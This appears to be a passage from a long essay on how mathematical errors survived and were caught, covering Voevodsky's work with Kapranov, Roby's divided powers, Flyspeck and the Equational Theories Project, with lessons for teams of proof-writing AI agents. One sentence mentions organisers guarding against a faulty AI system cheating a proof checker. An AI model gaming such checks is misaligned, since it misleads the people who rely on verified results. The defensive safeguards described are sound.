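In 1999–2000 Voevodsky gave twenty lectures on the foundations of the theory, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Vladimir Voevodsky 1966–2017*. Pierre Deligne, a professor there, took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered the mistake only then. The lemma could not be saved as stated, but he proved a weaker and more complicated lemma that was enough for every application. The corrected argument appeared in 2006, about 13 years after other people had started using the original.

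### A theorem that fails for the sphere

Voevodsky's other error, in a theorem, was far more serious. In topology, two shapes have the same homotopy type if, roughly, one can be continuously deformed into the other. Alexander Grothendieck proposed describing homotopy types with algebraic objects called ∞-groupoids. These consist of points, paths between points, deformations of paths, deformations of those deformations, and so on, with rules for combining them. The rules hold exactly in a strict ∞-groupoid, but in a weak one the two sides of a rule may differ by a further deformation.

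Mikhail Kapranov and Voevodsky claimed to prove that strict ∞-groupoids, which are much easier to work with than weak ones, describe every homotopy type. *Semi-strictification of (∞, n)-categories* (Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic, 2025) points out that if this were true, there would have been little reason to study weak ∞-groupoids. Voevodsky's essay dates Kapranov and Voevodsky's paper to 1989 and Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* dates it to 1990, but the journal volume is from 1991.

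The counterexample is by Carlos Simpson, who circulated a draft to a few people in the summer of 1997 and posted the paper in October 1998. Simpson, in *Homotopy types of strict 3-groupoids*, shows that no strict groupoid describes the surface of an ordinary sphere. The main obstacle takes only a few lines to explain. Take deformations that start and end with a path that stays at one point, and picture them as square tiles. Write a ∗ b for a beside b, and a ∘ b for a above b. Four tiles in a square give the same result whether we join the rows first or the columns:

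(a ∗ b) ∘ (c ∗ d) = (a ∘ c) ∗ (b ∘ d)

Let e be a blank tile that changes nothing. Then

a ∘ b = (a ∗ e) ∘ (e ∗ b) = (a ∘ e) ∗ (e ∘ b) = a ∗ b

a ∘ b = (e ∗ a) ∘ (b ∗ e) = (e ∘ b) ∗ (a ∘ e) = b ∗ a

So a ∗ b and b ∗ a are exactly equal in a strict groupoid. In a topological space, we can deform one into the other by sliding a past b, and that deformation carries information about the space. The sphere's homotopy type includes some of this information, but a strict groupoid cannot represent it.

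Specialists already knew this in principle. Ronald Brown and Philip Higgins had a similar result for a narrower kind of groupoid, and Berger had one for the standard way of turning groupoids into spaces. Kapranov and Voevodsky allowed more groupoids than Brown and Higgins and used their own construction, so neither result directly contradicted their claim. Simpson therefore wrote a proof that covers any reasonable construction, including Kapranov and Voevodsky's.

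### Why the counterexample did not settle the matter

Voevodsky was sure that he and Kapranov were right until the autumn of 2013, 15 years after Simpson's paper. He gives two reasons in his essay. Simpson could not say where the mistake in the 1991 proof was, so it was unclear whether the theorem or the counterexample was wrong. He and Kapranov also had strong reputations by 1998, and mathematicians rely largely on trust.

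A valid counterexample is enough to refute a result, but a reader who has checked neither proof sees only two conflicting papers. Simpson also worded his claim cautiously, saying that if two propositions in the 1991 paper are true, then its main corollary is false. Years later, *Weak identity arrows in higher categories* still summarized his conclusion as saying that one of the two papers contained an error.

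The two authors had also considered a similar criticism and convinced each other that it did not apply. Voevodsky does not say which criticism, but it may have been based on Brown and Higgins's result, since the 1991 paper explains why that result does not cover its groupoids. If so, Simpson's objection would have looked like one they had already answered.

The original proof was hard to check too. Kapranov and Voevodsky had left the proof of one proposition to the reader, and Simpson had to supply it. In *Diagrammatic sets and rewriting in weak higher categories*, Hadzihasanovic (2020) attributes Simpson's failure to find the mistake to the original paper's lack of detail and the intricacy of the subject.

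Voevodsky writes that Simpson's paper raised enough doubt for other mathematicians to stop using the theorem, but that nobody challenged him or Kapranov. Avoiding the theorem kept the error from spreading, which nobody had done with the lemma on transfers. It also left mathematicians with little need to settle which paper was right, and the two papers went on contradicting each other. Some specialists accepted Simpson's result before Voevodsky did. *On homotopy types modelized by strict ∞-groupoids* (2012) treats it as proved. Simon Henry wrote in *Non-unital polygraphs form a presheaf category* (2017) that most people seemed to accept it, though as far as he knew nobody had located the mistake in the earlier paper.

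Voevodsky told Nautilus that he and Kapranov had proved their claim in all the difficult cases, but that it was false in the simple case, which they "never bothered to check". In 2020 Hadzihasanovic traced the failure to one sentence in the proof of Lemma 3.4, which asserts that a series of elementary moves always leads from one diagram to another, and gave an example in which no such series exists. Hadzihasanovic also proved a version of the main result from the first half of the paper, so that half was at least partly sound.

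Someone could have settled the dispute by writing Simpson's argument as a formal proof, without finding that sentence. Proof assistants around 2000 were probably not capable of this, although Simpson was one of the few mathematicians then trying to improve them. An agent team with a modern proof checker doesn't have this limitation. When a counterexample conflicts with a lemma, the team can formalize the counterexample first and suspend everything that depends on the lemma in the meantime.

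Kapranov and Voevodsky made a further error in another paper of the early 1990s, which claimed that a geometric procedure turns polytopes, the higher-dimensional relatives of polygons, into diagrams of the kind used in higher category theory. *Framed Polytopes and Higher Categories* (Laplante-Anfossi, Medina-Mardones and Padrol, 2025) gives counterexamples from dimension 4 upwards. For some polytopes the procedure fails however it is set up, and for a random simplex (the analogue of a triangle) the chance of failure approaches 100% as the dimension grows. Nautilus had put Voevodsky's record at two errors in about 60 papers. The count is now at least three, including two from his work with Kapranov on closely related material. A team that finds an error in one agent's lemma should recheck that agent's other lemmas on the subject.

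### Roby's divided powers

The exponential function is a sum of terms of the form xⁿ/n!. In arithmetic modulo a prime p these terms stop making sense once n reaches p, because n! is then zero. Divided powers are a substitute. They are expressions γₙ(x) that follow the rules xⁿ/n! would follow, such as n! · γₙ(x) = xⁿ, but involve no division. Roby developed the theory in the 1960s. Pierre Berthelot relied on it when he built crystalline cohomology, which number theorists have used heavily since the 1970s. It also enters the modern proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Kevin Buzzard's project is writing in Lean. (The proof that AI agents have since formalized follows an older route, as Buzzard's blog Xena, in *FLT*, explains.)

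Buzzard described the problem in a December 2024 post, *Fermat's Last Theorem — how it's going*. That summer, Antoine Chambert-Loir and María Inés de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing divided powers in Lean when one of Roby's arguments failed. Lemma 8 of his 1965 paper quotes a lemma from his 1963 paper. The earlier lemma says that changing the number system before or after constructing the divided powers gives the same result. When Roby applied it, he left out one of the two changes.

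Lemma 8 appears to be false as stated. Roby used it to prove that the algebra he had constructed has divided powers. That theorem is true, but his proof doesn't work. Roby dropped a detail when he carried his own result from one paper to the next, which is distillation loss within a single author's work.

According to Buzzard, every expert he asked was confident that the error could be fixed, because fifty years of use would have exposed a real fault in crystalline cohomology. But Lean requires a complete proof, and Roby, Berthelot and Grothendieck were no longer alive to supply one. The number theorist Brian Conrad then pointed out a different proof in the appendix of a book by Berthelot and Arthur Ogus. When Buzzard told Ogus how useful the appendix had been, Ogus replied that it contained several errors, which he thought he could fix.

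Wheeler (2024) shared the news on a mailing list for another proof checker, under the heading *Mathematicians found – and fixed – an error in a 60-year-old proof*, and took it as support for that community's old argument that formalization exposes such errors. Buzzard (2025), in the abstract of his talk *Formalizing Fermat*, includes the gaps his project had found in old mathematics among its unexpected consequences.

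### What reuse shows about a lemma

Voevodsky thought there was a reason readers had missed his mistake. He wrote that a technical argument "is hardly ever checked in detail" if its author is trusted and it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. The resemblance may be the most dangerous of these conditions, because readers can fill in a familiar step from memory without reading it. Roby's misquotation is an extreme case, since it differs from a true lemma by one missing operation. Roby's work was also a standard reference, so people who needed it had little reason to recheck the proofs. The Kapranov–Voevodsky theorem looked plausible for a different reason, which was that most specialists expected Grothendieck's idea to be right in some form, and weak ∞-groupoids are the natural way to make it work.

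Reuse is a sign that people trust a lemma, but it can also expose an error, because someone may derive something absurd from a false lemma. This happens only if they use the part that is false. Suppose a lemma makes a claim about all whole numbers that is true only of even numbers, and everyone who cites it needs it only for even numbers. A thousand papers could cite the lemma without deriving anything false from it. Voevodsky's lemma seems to have been like this, since the weaker replacement covered every application. Roby's readers mostly needed his main theorem, which is true, so they had no reason to notice the error either.

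The experts who trusted crystalline cohomology were reasoning well, because fifty years of successful use is good evidence for the results people used. It is much weaker evidence for Lemma 8, which most of these experts had probably never looked at.

People found both mistakes when they had to work through every step of an argument. Deligne was taking notes on a course of lectures, and Chambert-Loir and de Frutos-Fernández were formalizing Roby's work in Lean. Seminars and citations had not required this. Even close reading can miss an error, as when Agélas worked through the proof of a false theorem and reused its argument (Section 1). For a team of agents, the number of citations is a poor guide to which lemmas are safe. A better guide is the number of agents that have proved the lemma again from its statement alone.

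Heavily used lemmas should also be checked first, because an error in them would do the most damage. Mathematicians did almost the reverse with these two lemmas, because the more people relied on them, the less reason anyone had to recheck the proofs from scratch.

### The theory survived, and Voevodsky was still alarmed

The reassuring reading of this history is that mathematics is robust. Motivic cohomology needed only the weaker lemma, and crystalline cohomology is as sound as the experts said. Both errors were fixable, in the sense used of the classification. Even the false theorem left something useful behind. Simpson conjectured that most of the strict rules could be kept if the blank tile were allowed to be weak, and Chanavat and Hadzihasanovic describe substantial progress on that idea, including Henry's proof of one version. Buzzard is equally relaxed about the theorem he is formalizing.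 "Everyone knows the proof is fine", according to Buzzard, in *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*

Voevodsky found the same events frightening. He had been working on what he called 2-theories, where the arguments were far more complicated than the one in which a mistake had survived for years. He did not see who would catch his errors, and he largely gave up research driven by curiosity. Nautilus connects this with his acceptance of Simpson's result in 2013, but Voevodsky, in his own essay, dates it to around the time he found the error in the lemma on transfers. The earlier date fits better with an email from September 2002, reproduced in Grayson's *Voevodsky’s contribution to the foundation of mathematics* (2022), in which Voevodsky asks whether anyone is developing a computer language for verifying mathematics.

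He was worried partly about how much time checking takes. He told Nautilus that a mathematician's work is 5% creative insight and 95% checking one's own results, and that more original ideas need more checking. He also described a slow decline in standards. An author under pressure to publish leaves out details, a competitor sees this and leaves out more, and their students learn that this is how to write a proof. An agent trained on such papers could also learn to leave out details.

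The reassuring reading is right about these two theories, but it is less reliable as a forecast. We hear about old errors in successful theories partly because the theories were successful enough for somebody to go back and rebuild them. In Bloch's paper, by contrast, one bad paragraph left most of the results unsupported for years. The repairs to the two theories also depended on particular people. Voevodsky was alive to fix his own lemma, and Conrad happened to know about an appendix. A team of agents that discards each member's working notes may have neither advantage, so Voevodsky's alarm is more warranted for such a team than for number theorists.

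By 2014 Voevodsky was doing his mathematics with a proof assistant and no longer went home worrying about mistakes. He predicted in *Univalent Foundations* (2014), the lecture behind the essay, that proof assistants would sooner or later become the norm. He also expected them to change collaboration. In remarks reported in SciLogs' *Voevodsky's Mathematical Revolution*, he argued that working with someone requires enormous trust because checking their work carefully is too much effort. If a computer does the checking, he said, people can work with anyone, on projects that were too large to be practical before.

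## The Kepler conjecture: referees who could not finish, then a machine-checked proof

Voevodsky started using a proof assistant because he did not see who else would catch his mistakes. Thomas Hales turned to one after twelve referees studied his proof of the Kepler conjecture for years and gave up, unable to certify it. The conjecture, which dates from 1611, is about the densest way to pack equal balls, and Hales and Samuel Ferguson had announced the proof in August 1998. Hales then led a project to write a proof that a computer could check, and the project finished in 2014.

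### The 1998 proof

The oranges in a greengrocer's pyramid fill about 74% of the space, or exactly π/√18, and Kepler's claim is that no arrangement does better. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, state it for balls of radius 1 by counting the centres that lie inside a large sphere of radius r. For every packing there is a number c such that, whenever r is at least 1,

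number of centres ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

One ball takes up 1/r³ of the large sphere, so the balls fill a fraction of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term accounts for balls near the edge and approaches zero as r grows.

*The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, 2024) explains why the obvious method of proof, which works for discs in the plane, fails for balls. The method is to assign each ball all the points closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre, and then show that no ball can have a smaller region than in the pyramid. But a ball whose region is a regular dodecahedron does have a smaller one. Regular dodecahedra do not fit together to fill space, so other balls nearby must have larger regions. Hales therefore divided space in a more complicated way, which reduced the conjecture to a question about one ball and its near neighbours.

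Computers did most of the rest. The arrangement of neighbours around a ball can be drawn as a graph, a network of points and lines. The graph of any counterexample must satisfy a long list of conditions, and graphs that satisfy them are called tame. One program listed all the tame graphs, and the original list had 5,128 entries. Another program tried to show, for each graph, that no real balls could be arranged that way, by replacing hard conditions with easier linear ones. For example, suppose that x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. We can replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y is at least 4. Then x + y must be at least 6 and at most 3, which is impossible.

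A third body of code proved nearly a thousand inequalities that the other steps relied on. It used interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges instead of single numbers. The 2015 preprint by Hales and colleagues gives the example of x − arctan x, where x is between 1 and 2. Computing the range of each term separately and subtracting gives a range from −0.11 to 1.22, which doesn't show whether the expression is always positive. By also using the expression's rate of change, the program can narrow the range to between 0.108 and 0.927, which proves that it is. When this is not enough, the program cuts the input range into smaller pieces and repeats the calculation on each.

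The list of graphs has the same role here as the list of cases in the classification of finite simple groups. It can include unnecessary graphs, which only add some computing time, but a missing graph would leave a possible counterexample that nobody had ruled out.

### Twelve referees

Hales and Ferguson submitted the proof to the *Annals of Mathematics*, which assigned twelve referees, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. Most journals use one to three. Most of the reviewing took place in a seminar at Eötvös University over three years, according to an editors' foreword quoted in *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (Hales, Harrison and colleagues, 2009). The reviewers checked specific assertions and found them "essentially correct in every case tested".

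Fejes Tóth reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of it. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, told Hales that the referees would never certify all of it because they had run out of energy. This well-documented verification bottleneck involved a single proof by two people.

The amount of material was part of the problem. The 2009 revision reports more than 50,000 lines of code by Hales and another 137,000 by Ferguson, although many of Ferguson's were copies. The authors had run the programs thousands of times over four years, and some of the calculations were hard to find even with numbered labels. The text was also difficult because it consisted of several papers with slightly different notation and definitions. The authors did not want to spend another year reworking it. MacPherson wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led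 to a definite answer.

Checking only some parts of the proof, however carefully, left doubt about the whole. Suppose the referees had verified 100 of a thousand inequalities, chosen at random. If one of the thousand were false, they would miss it nine times out of ten. If ten were false, they would miss all ten about a third of the time. The editors noted that these inequalities had "little internal structure", so the truth of one was little evidence for the next, whereas in many proofs a false step conflicts with the steps around it.

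The referees also relied on the program that listed the tame graphs, but according to the 2009 revision they gave it no more than "a passing glance". The program had more than 2,000 lines of Java, and the published papers only sketched its method.

The journal published the proof anyway and issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs with it. The policy, still on the Annals of Mathematics' *Editorial Board* page, has referees check the human part in the traditional way. They need not check the computer part line by line and may instead examine the authors' precautions against error. Hales and Ferguson had taken several, such as writing independent programs for the inequalities and comparing the results. The University of Pittsburgh's *The Changing Nature of Proof* records that an abridged version appeared in November 2005. Another journal printed the full proof in July 2006, nearly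 eight years after submission. Readers could conclude that the method was sound and the authors had been careful, which is less than they would normally conclude from a paper in the *Annals*.

### A plan that could be divided

Hales announced the formal project in January 2003 and called it Flyspeck, a word containing the initials of "formal proof of Kepler". The team worked from a "blueprint", a more detailed proof in ordinary mathematical prose, rather than from the published proof, and revised it whenever the formal work exposed a problem. Hales's first attempt to write everything out grew to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. In 2007 Christian Marchal introduced a better way of dividing space, which shortened the text but lengthened the calculations. Hales recalls asking himself each week whether to improve the mathematics or formalize what he had, and improving it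 was the better choice until shortly before the end.

Much of the rewriting made the proof easier to divide among contributors. The team made the chapters as independent as possible, broke long proofs into short lemmas and stated every hypothesis. They used only a few major concepts, because each one needed its own library of supporting lemmas. They put about 200 lemmas of elementary geometry in a separate collection, since contributors could understand them without knowing anything about the conjecture.

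Each lemma also had a random seven-letter identifier, such as OUIJTWY, which stayed the same in the blueprint and the formal proof when the numbering changed. The identifiers helped Flyspeck avoid the kind of mismatch that developed between the outline and the code in the physics project described in Section 1. Keeping the blueprint and the formal proof consistent still took considerable effort, and Hales would want software to do it in any second attempt.

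Tobias Nipkow's group in Munich took on the list of graphs, which Gertrud Bauer had begun formalizing for a doctoral thesis, and a group in Hanoi worked on the text. When the team announced the project's completion, it named Hoang Le Truong as chief formalizer and Alexey Solovyev as chief programmer. Solovyev completed the linear programs and the inequalities, while John Harrison built most of the libraries of geometry and analysis. Hales writes that any formal proof of a lemma advanced the project, no matter who produced it or how. Nobody had to rely on an author's reputation, as the group theorists had relied on Walter's and Mason's.

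The loose organization also caused trouble. The project ended up with three subtly different libraries for handling lists. The people working on the graphs and the people working on the text had used very different definitions of planarity, which is roughly the property that one can draw a graph without lines crossing. Each group's theorems were correct under its own definition, but somebody had to prove how the two definitions were related before anyone could combine the results.

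### Checking and joining the parts

Nipkow's group used the proof checker Isabelle, and everyone else used HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long. The main part of the proof takes about five hours to check on one processor, and the 43,078 linear programs take about 15 hours. The inequalities took much longer, because HOL Light carried out every arithmetic step as a logical inference instead of using the processor's arithmetic. The team divided them into more than 23,000 smaller inequalities and checked these on Microsoft's cloud in July and August 2014. This took about 5,000 processor-hours, or less than a week on 32 cores in parallel. A second run at Radboud University in October took about 9,370 processor-hours and gave identical results.

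No single session of HOL Light contains the whole proof. The main session proves that the Kepler conjecture is true if the inequalities hold and the list of tame graphs is complete. The inequalities had been proved in many separate sessions, and HOL Light does not normally accept a theorem from another session without a full proof. The team therefore wrote a special version that accepts one only if the theorem and every definition, type and axiom behind it are the same in both sessions. It checks this by comparing short fingerprints computed from the full text. This rules out the sort of mistake in Section 1, where two agents used N for different numbers. Combining the results also confirmed that none was missing.

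The team proved in Isabelle that the graph list was complete. They had no suitable tool for transferring the result to HOL Light, so they translated the statement by hand and left the proof in Isabelle. They declared the project complete on 10 August 2014.

### The errors that turned up

Hales and colleagues report correcting hundreds of small errors. The list in the 2009 revision includes 0.2274 printed instead of 0.02274 and a definition they had accidentally dropped. In one lemma, a bound did not follow from the theorem cited for it, and fixing this required several new computer calculations.

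The most significant error was in the main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. The original argument slid groups of points (the centres of balls) around until certain regions had simple polygons as boundaries. It did not rule out that another point might block the way. The repair, about 13 pages long, proves that this never happens. The error was local, but it was in the written argument, which the referees were supposed to check in the traditional way.

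*Mathematics and the formal turn* (2023) counts this as the one major correction that came from the formalization, which is fair if formalization includes the preparation. Hales and colleagues noticed the gap while writing the blueprint. The credit therefore belongs to people who had to spell out every step, as it did when Deligne took notes on Voevodsky's lectures.

Formalization also exposed a bug in the Java program, in code that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation never ran that code, so its list of graphs was complete, and removing duplicates and graphs that were not tame left 2,771. But in an early draft of the blueprint, the bug caused the program to miss two graphs. A referee who reran the 1998 calculation would have got the right answer and had no reason to suspect a bug. Agents that reuse a program on a new problem risk triggering a hidden bug like this one, even if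 all the program's earlier results were correct.

Cambridge University Press' *Proving the Kepler Conjecture* says the formal proof settles whether the 1998 proof is valid. More accurately, the formal proof settles the conjecture. The team formalized a different proof, so they are careful not to vouch for the 1998 proof or its code.

### What the two kinds of checking cost

| | Refereeing | Formalization |
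|---|---|---|
| People | 12 referees | 22 authors, with further contributors |
| Time | Nearly 8 years from submission to full publication | About 11½ years |
| Effort | Not recorded | About 20 work-years |
| Result | 99% certain, not certified | All parts checked, one statement translated by hand |

Nobody recorded the referees' hours, but if all twelve had spent a quarter of their time on the proof for three years, the total would be nine work-years. Formalization probably took more work, but its 20 work-years also produced a new version of the proof and libraries that others can use. The 20-work-year figure is Hales's own estimate and matches his initial forecast, so it is best treated as approximate.

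Rechecking the proof now takes much less work. A new panel of referees would have had to begin again, but anyone with a laptop can recheck the main part of the formal proof in five hours, or in 40 minutes from a recorded version. The team's paper still had to be refereed, and the journal, which received it in November 2014, accepted it in December 2016.

### What people still had to trust

A bug in HOL Light is unlikely to have caused an error in the main part of the proof, because the team also replayed that part in a separate checker, HOL Zero. The graph list depends on more software, because Isabelle translated the enumeration into an ordinary programming language, ran it and accepted the answer as a theorem. At least three parties have run all the verifications: the team, Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. Repeating a run can reveal a faulty machine or a missing file, but not a wrong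 definition.

People therefore have to read the definitions, and the team tried to make this easy. They stated the conjecture by counting balls so that readers would not need a formal theory of volume, and they proved a theorem listing the expected properties of basic terms such as square root, π and distance. Only a small part of such an audit needs a specialist in the mathematics. Mark Adams, who described how to audit the project, wrote that "the auditor must assume malicious intent" and should not argue that an innocent error is improbable. This rule is also sensible for proofs by AI agents, and it is the reason for tools such as Comparator.

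Hales considers the hand-translated statement the weakest part of the proof. Suppose the HOL Light version of "tame" had accidentally admitted one more graph than the Isabelle version. The Isabelle theorem would not cover that graph, yet both programs would still accept their own parts of the proof. The team considers such an error unlikely, because the translation required no mathematical reasoning and both systems generated their lists of graphs from the same file. In 2018 Freek Wiedijk and Harrison produced another, partly automated translation. Solovyev's experiments suggest that HOL Light could verify the whole list in about 3,000 hours. Hales adds that someone still needs to check whether the two translations agree.

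## The Equational Theories Project: open contribution with machine checking

The Flyspeck team accepted a formal proof of a lemma from anyone, but its contributors were checking an argument that Hales already had. In the Polymath projects, which began on Timothy Gowers's blog in 2009, large groups of volunteers used blog comments and wikis to look for new proofs. Anyone could post an idea, but human moderators had to review the contributions and fit them together, so a project could grow only as large as a few experts could manage.

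Terence Tao predicted in 2014 that hundreds of mathematicians might work on one project and that computers might check the results, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math* (2026). He launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try this. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than fifty people contributed and that they had answered 22,028,942 questions by 14 April 2025.

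### Which laws imply which

The questions are about magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. The whole numbers with addition are an example. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, ignoring differences such as the names of the variables. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. The project asked whether the first law implies the second for each ordered pair of different laws, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 questions.

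To prove an implication, we can substitute into the first law until the second appears. Law 14 on the project's list is

x = y ◇ (x ◇ y)

It holds for all x and y, so we can put y ◇ x in place of y:

x = (y ◇ x) ◇ (x ◇ (y ◇ x))

Law 14 with x and y exchanged gives x ◇ (y ◇ x) = y. Therefore x = (y ◇ x) ◇ y, which is law 29.

One magma is enough to refute an implication. For example, the commutative law does not imply the associative law, (x ◇ y) ◇ z = x ◇ (y ◇ z). The operation x ◇ y = 1 − xy on the numbers 0 and 1 is commutative because xy = yx, but it is not associative because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 1 = 1 ◇ 1 = 0, while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 1) = 0 ◇ 1 = 1.

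A single magma can refute many implications. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it refutes 459,400 implications. Contributors searched all roughly 4.3 billion magmas with two to four elements, and 524 of these were enough to refute 96.3% of the false implications. Some answers follow from others, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. The project had to prove 10,657 implications and 586,925 refutations directly, about 2.7% of the total. About 37% of the implications are true.

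### From a claim to a Lean proof

At first Tao posted lists of tasks on a chat forum and recorded by hand who had claimed each one. By the third day this was "extraordinarily time-consuming", according to Tao's *Thoughts and impressions thread* (2024), a public log to which other participants added. The organisers moved the tasks to a board on GitHub, a site for sharing code. A contributor claimed a task by commenting on it, and software stopped anyone else from claiming it. Contributors who got stuck could give a task back. When a contributor submitted Lean code, software compiled it and ran further checks, and a maintainer reviewed it before adding it to the shared repository.

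Contributors could also announce a result without a Lean proof. The Equational Theories Project labeled such results "conjectured", even if someone had written a full argument in prose, and counted them separately from proven ones. Such a label would have made it public that Mason's quasithin case was unfinished. In a November 2024 thread named after three difficult laws, *713, 1289, 1447*, Tao counted 61 implications that had informal proofs but no Lean proofs.

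The project had proved or refuted 99.866% of the implications within nine days. By late November contributors had at least an informal answer to every remaining question, but formalizing the last of these answers in Lean took nearly five more months. One participant, Mario Carneiro, worried that the people with the ideas would get bored and move on before anyone had written down the details. Verification was still a bottleneck, though everyone could see which results still had to be checked.

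The last of them was the proof that law 1729 does not imply law 817, which took just over 4,000 lines of Lean. In March 2025, Tao's *Crowdsourcing the proof of 1729 != 817* divided the remaining work into separate tasks for volunteers. One task was to show that certain objects would be enough for a counterexample, and others were to construct those objects.

### What the automated provers did

Automated theorem provers, which search for proofs by applying fixed logical rules, proved most of the true implications. Tao's 2026 post *Mathematics Distillation Challenge* calls them "good old fashioned AI". To prove that one law implies another, the main prover, Vampire, assumes that the first holds and the second fails, then derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. After a large Vampire run in early October 2024, nobody found another true implication, apart from some that hold only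 for finite magmas.

Daniel Weber suspected at the time that the remaining implications were all false. Weber (2024), in *Is it plausable that all remaining implications are false?*, noted that Vampire could prove every known true implication in less than 0.05 seconds and found no more when given five seconds for each. This evidence was circumstantial, but it gave people a reason to look for counterexamples, and the remaining implications did turn out to be false. Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later found that Vampire alone can prove all the true implications and refute the vast majority of the false ones.

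The hardest refutations needed human work, and one of the main methods was the greedy construction. It starts from a partly filled multiplication table and fills in the gaps one at a time, adding new elements as needed and following rules that guarantee no step breaks the law. The result is an infinite magma, so no search through finite tables could find it.

Language models contributed little. They helped write code for the project's visual tools, and ChatGPT once guessed a set of rewriting rules that settled every question about what one law implies. On most of the difficult implications, they suggested nothing that the participants could not already propose. Bolan and colleagues limit this judgment to the models publicly available during the project.

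### Work from people and programs that nobody had vetted

Provers have bugs too, so contributors wrote scripts to rebuild each proof in Lean. Every proof had to pass Lean's check, whether it came from a professor, an amateur or a program. Voevodsky had predicted that computer checking would let people work with anyone, and this project is good evidence for that. Matthew Bolan, the paper's first author, knew no Lean and contributed mathematical arguments that others could formalize.

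The organisers also considered deliberate cheating by a mischievous person or a faulty AI system. Their software rejected proofs that relied on assumptions outside a short trusted list. They banned a shortcut that would have required trusting Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and they ran the proofs through a second checker.

Maintainers still had to review the definitions, but checking that the formal statements meant what was intended was easier than in most formal projects because all the questions have the same form. Someone who has checked the definition of a magma and the list of short equations knows what each of the 22 million answers means.

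The least protected step was combining the results. Programs outside Lean worked out which further answers followed from the 597,582 direct ones, and as of December 2025 no single Lean theorem covered everything. Vlad Tsyrklevich, who worked on these calculations, warned that a bug in them could make the results less complete than people believed. Flyspeck was also weakest where separately checked parts were combined.

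Maintainers also created tasks, repaired scripts, helped people who were stuck and settled conventions, such as which symbol to use for the operation. Shreyas Srinivas, one of the first maintainers, called it a full-time job and thought that having more of them would have improved reviews of the automated contributions. With too few maintainers, the project developed its own theory of free magmas before anybody noticed that Mathlib already had one, and Lean accepted the duplicate because it was correct.

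### The recorded mistakes

Several mistakes were in the software and calculations around the proofs. On the seventh day, a reporting error briefly led participants to believe that they had proved or conjectured 99.958% of the implications. Tao's log for the same day corrects the figure to about 95%. In November, Tsyrklevich announced that the results for finite magmas were not complete after all, because of a bug in Tsyrklevich's own calculations.

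Other mistakes came from misstating a problem in a prover's input. Suppose we want to state in the program Prover9 that y = z whenever y ◇ x = z ◇ x. With the brackets in the wrong place, Prover9 reads this as "if y ◇ x = z ◇ x for all x, y and z, then any two elements are equal", which is a much weaker condition. Slips of this kind produced false proofs of the one implication that is still open, even though the prover's deductions from its input were valid. Rebuilding such a proof in Lean would expose the slip, because the theorem to be proved is stated separately in Lean.

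Informal proofs also had errors, and people found some of them by reading. Nielsen (2024) posted a proof in *1076 !=> 3* and reported having "triple-checked everything", but a later edit fixed some minor errors in the treatment of cases. Bolan carefully read most of the proofs still waiting for formalization and found the last few errors in the argument about law 1722. In other cases, an author withdrew a proof after someone on the forum pointed out a difficulty.

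Nobody gave the same attention to the proof that law 1516 does not imply law 255. Monticone (2024), in *GREEDY-GREEDY HYBRID*, announced that three people were starting to formalize it, and by late January they had found three problems, only one of which was easy to fix. According to Lorenzo Luccioli, one of the three formalizers, part of the argument had at least eight cases. The informal proof mentioned only one, which was fine, but two of the others were not. Luccioli doubted that an ordinary review would have caught this. The team repaired the argument and the result stood, so the errors were local.

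Another participant, Andrés Goens, asked whether Lean had caught these errors or had helped to cause them. Tao thought it had partly caused them, because everyone knew that Lean would check the proof eventually, so nobody had checked it carefully by hand. He also blamed his own write-up, which described a complicated construction as a series of adjustments to a simpler one instead of breaking it into small lemmas.

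Tao added that people had read earlier proofs more closely because they wanted to adapt the methods to other laws, whereas this proof was one of the last. Reuse had not exposed the error in Roby's lemma, but his readers needed only the results, while reusing a method requires people to work through the proof in detail.

Leaving the checking to Lean did little harm here because hardly anything depended on the refutation in the meantime. It would be riskier for a team of agents that starts building on a lemma while its formal proof is still in a queue.

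### Answers without explanations

Early in the project, Yakov Pechersky asked whether people would prefer a complete set of certified answers from a black box, or no answers but a good way of organizing such work. Tao preferred the second but thought the project could have both. The project produced new constructions and some interesting algebra, but most of the 22 million answers have a proof but no further explanation.

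Tao had hoped for "mathematics from Mars", a deep implication that conventional mathematics had missed. The project found none, since the provers could prove every true implication. In November 2024 he could not say why a few laws had been so much harder than the rest. Several standard methods had all failed on some of them, but this might have been chance.

Bolan and colleagues suspect that the order of work also affected what people learned. By using provers so early, they may have missed more interesting proofs that a person could read. The reverse happened with law 854, for which contributors developed an elaborate theory that they would not have developed if someone had first found the finite counterexamples that later made it unnecessary.

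A small neural network trained on 60% of the equation pairs predicted the answers for a separate test set with 99.7% accuracy. Training on only 0.5% still gave 98.9%. The network must have picked up some pattern in the equations, but nobody has worked out what it is. At 99.7% accuracy, it would still get about 66,000 of the 22 million answers wrong.

### Why the problem suited the method

Tao chose a problem that would divide easily. Each question was short and had a definite answer, and a contributor could work on a few without understanding anyone else's part. Most needed little specialist knowledge. People could start almost at once, whereas an earlier formalization project of Tao's had spent its first days building a shared theory of entropy. The questions also ranged from trivial to very hard, so an idea that failed on a hard one might still settle a thousand easier ones.

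The independence limited how far an error could spread, but it was incomplete because implications could be chained. The law x = y, which holds only in a magma with one element, implies all the others. If the project had accepted a false proof that the commutative law implies x = y, the programs would have marked the commutative law as implying all 4,693 other laws. That would have contradicted the refutation with 1 − xy and many others like it. The project was looking for both proofs and counterexamples, so a false answer was likely to contradict a true one.

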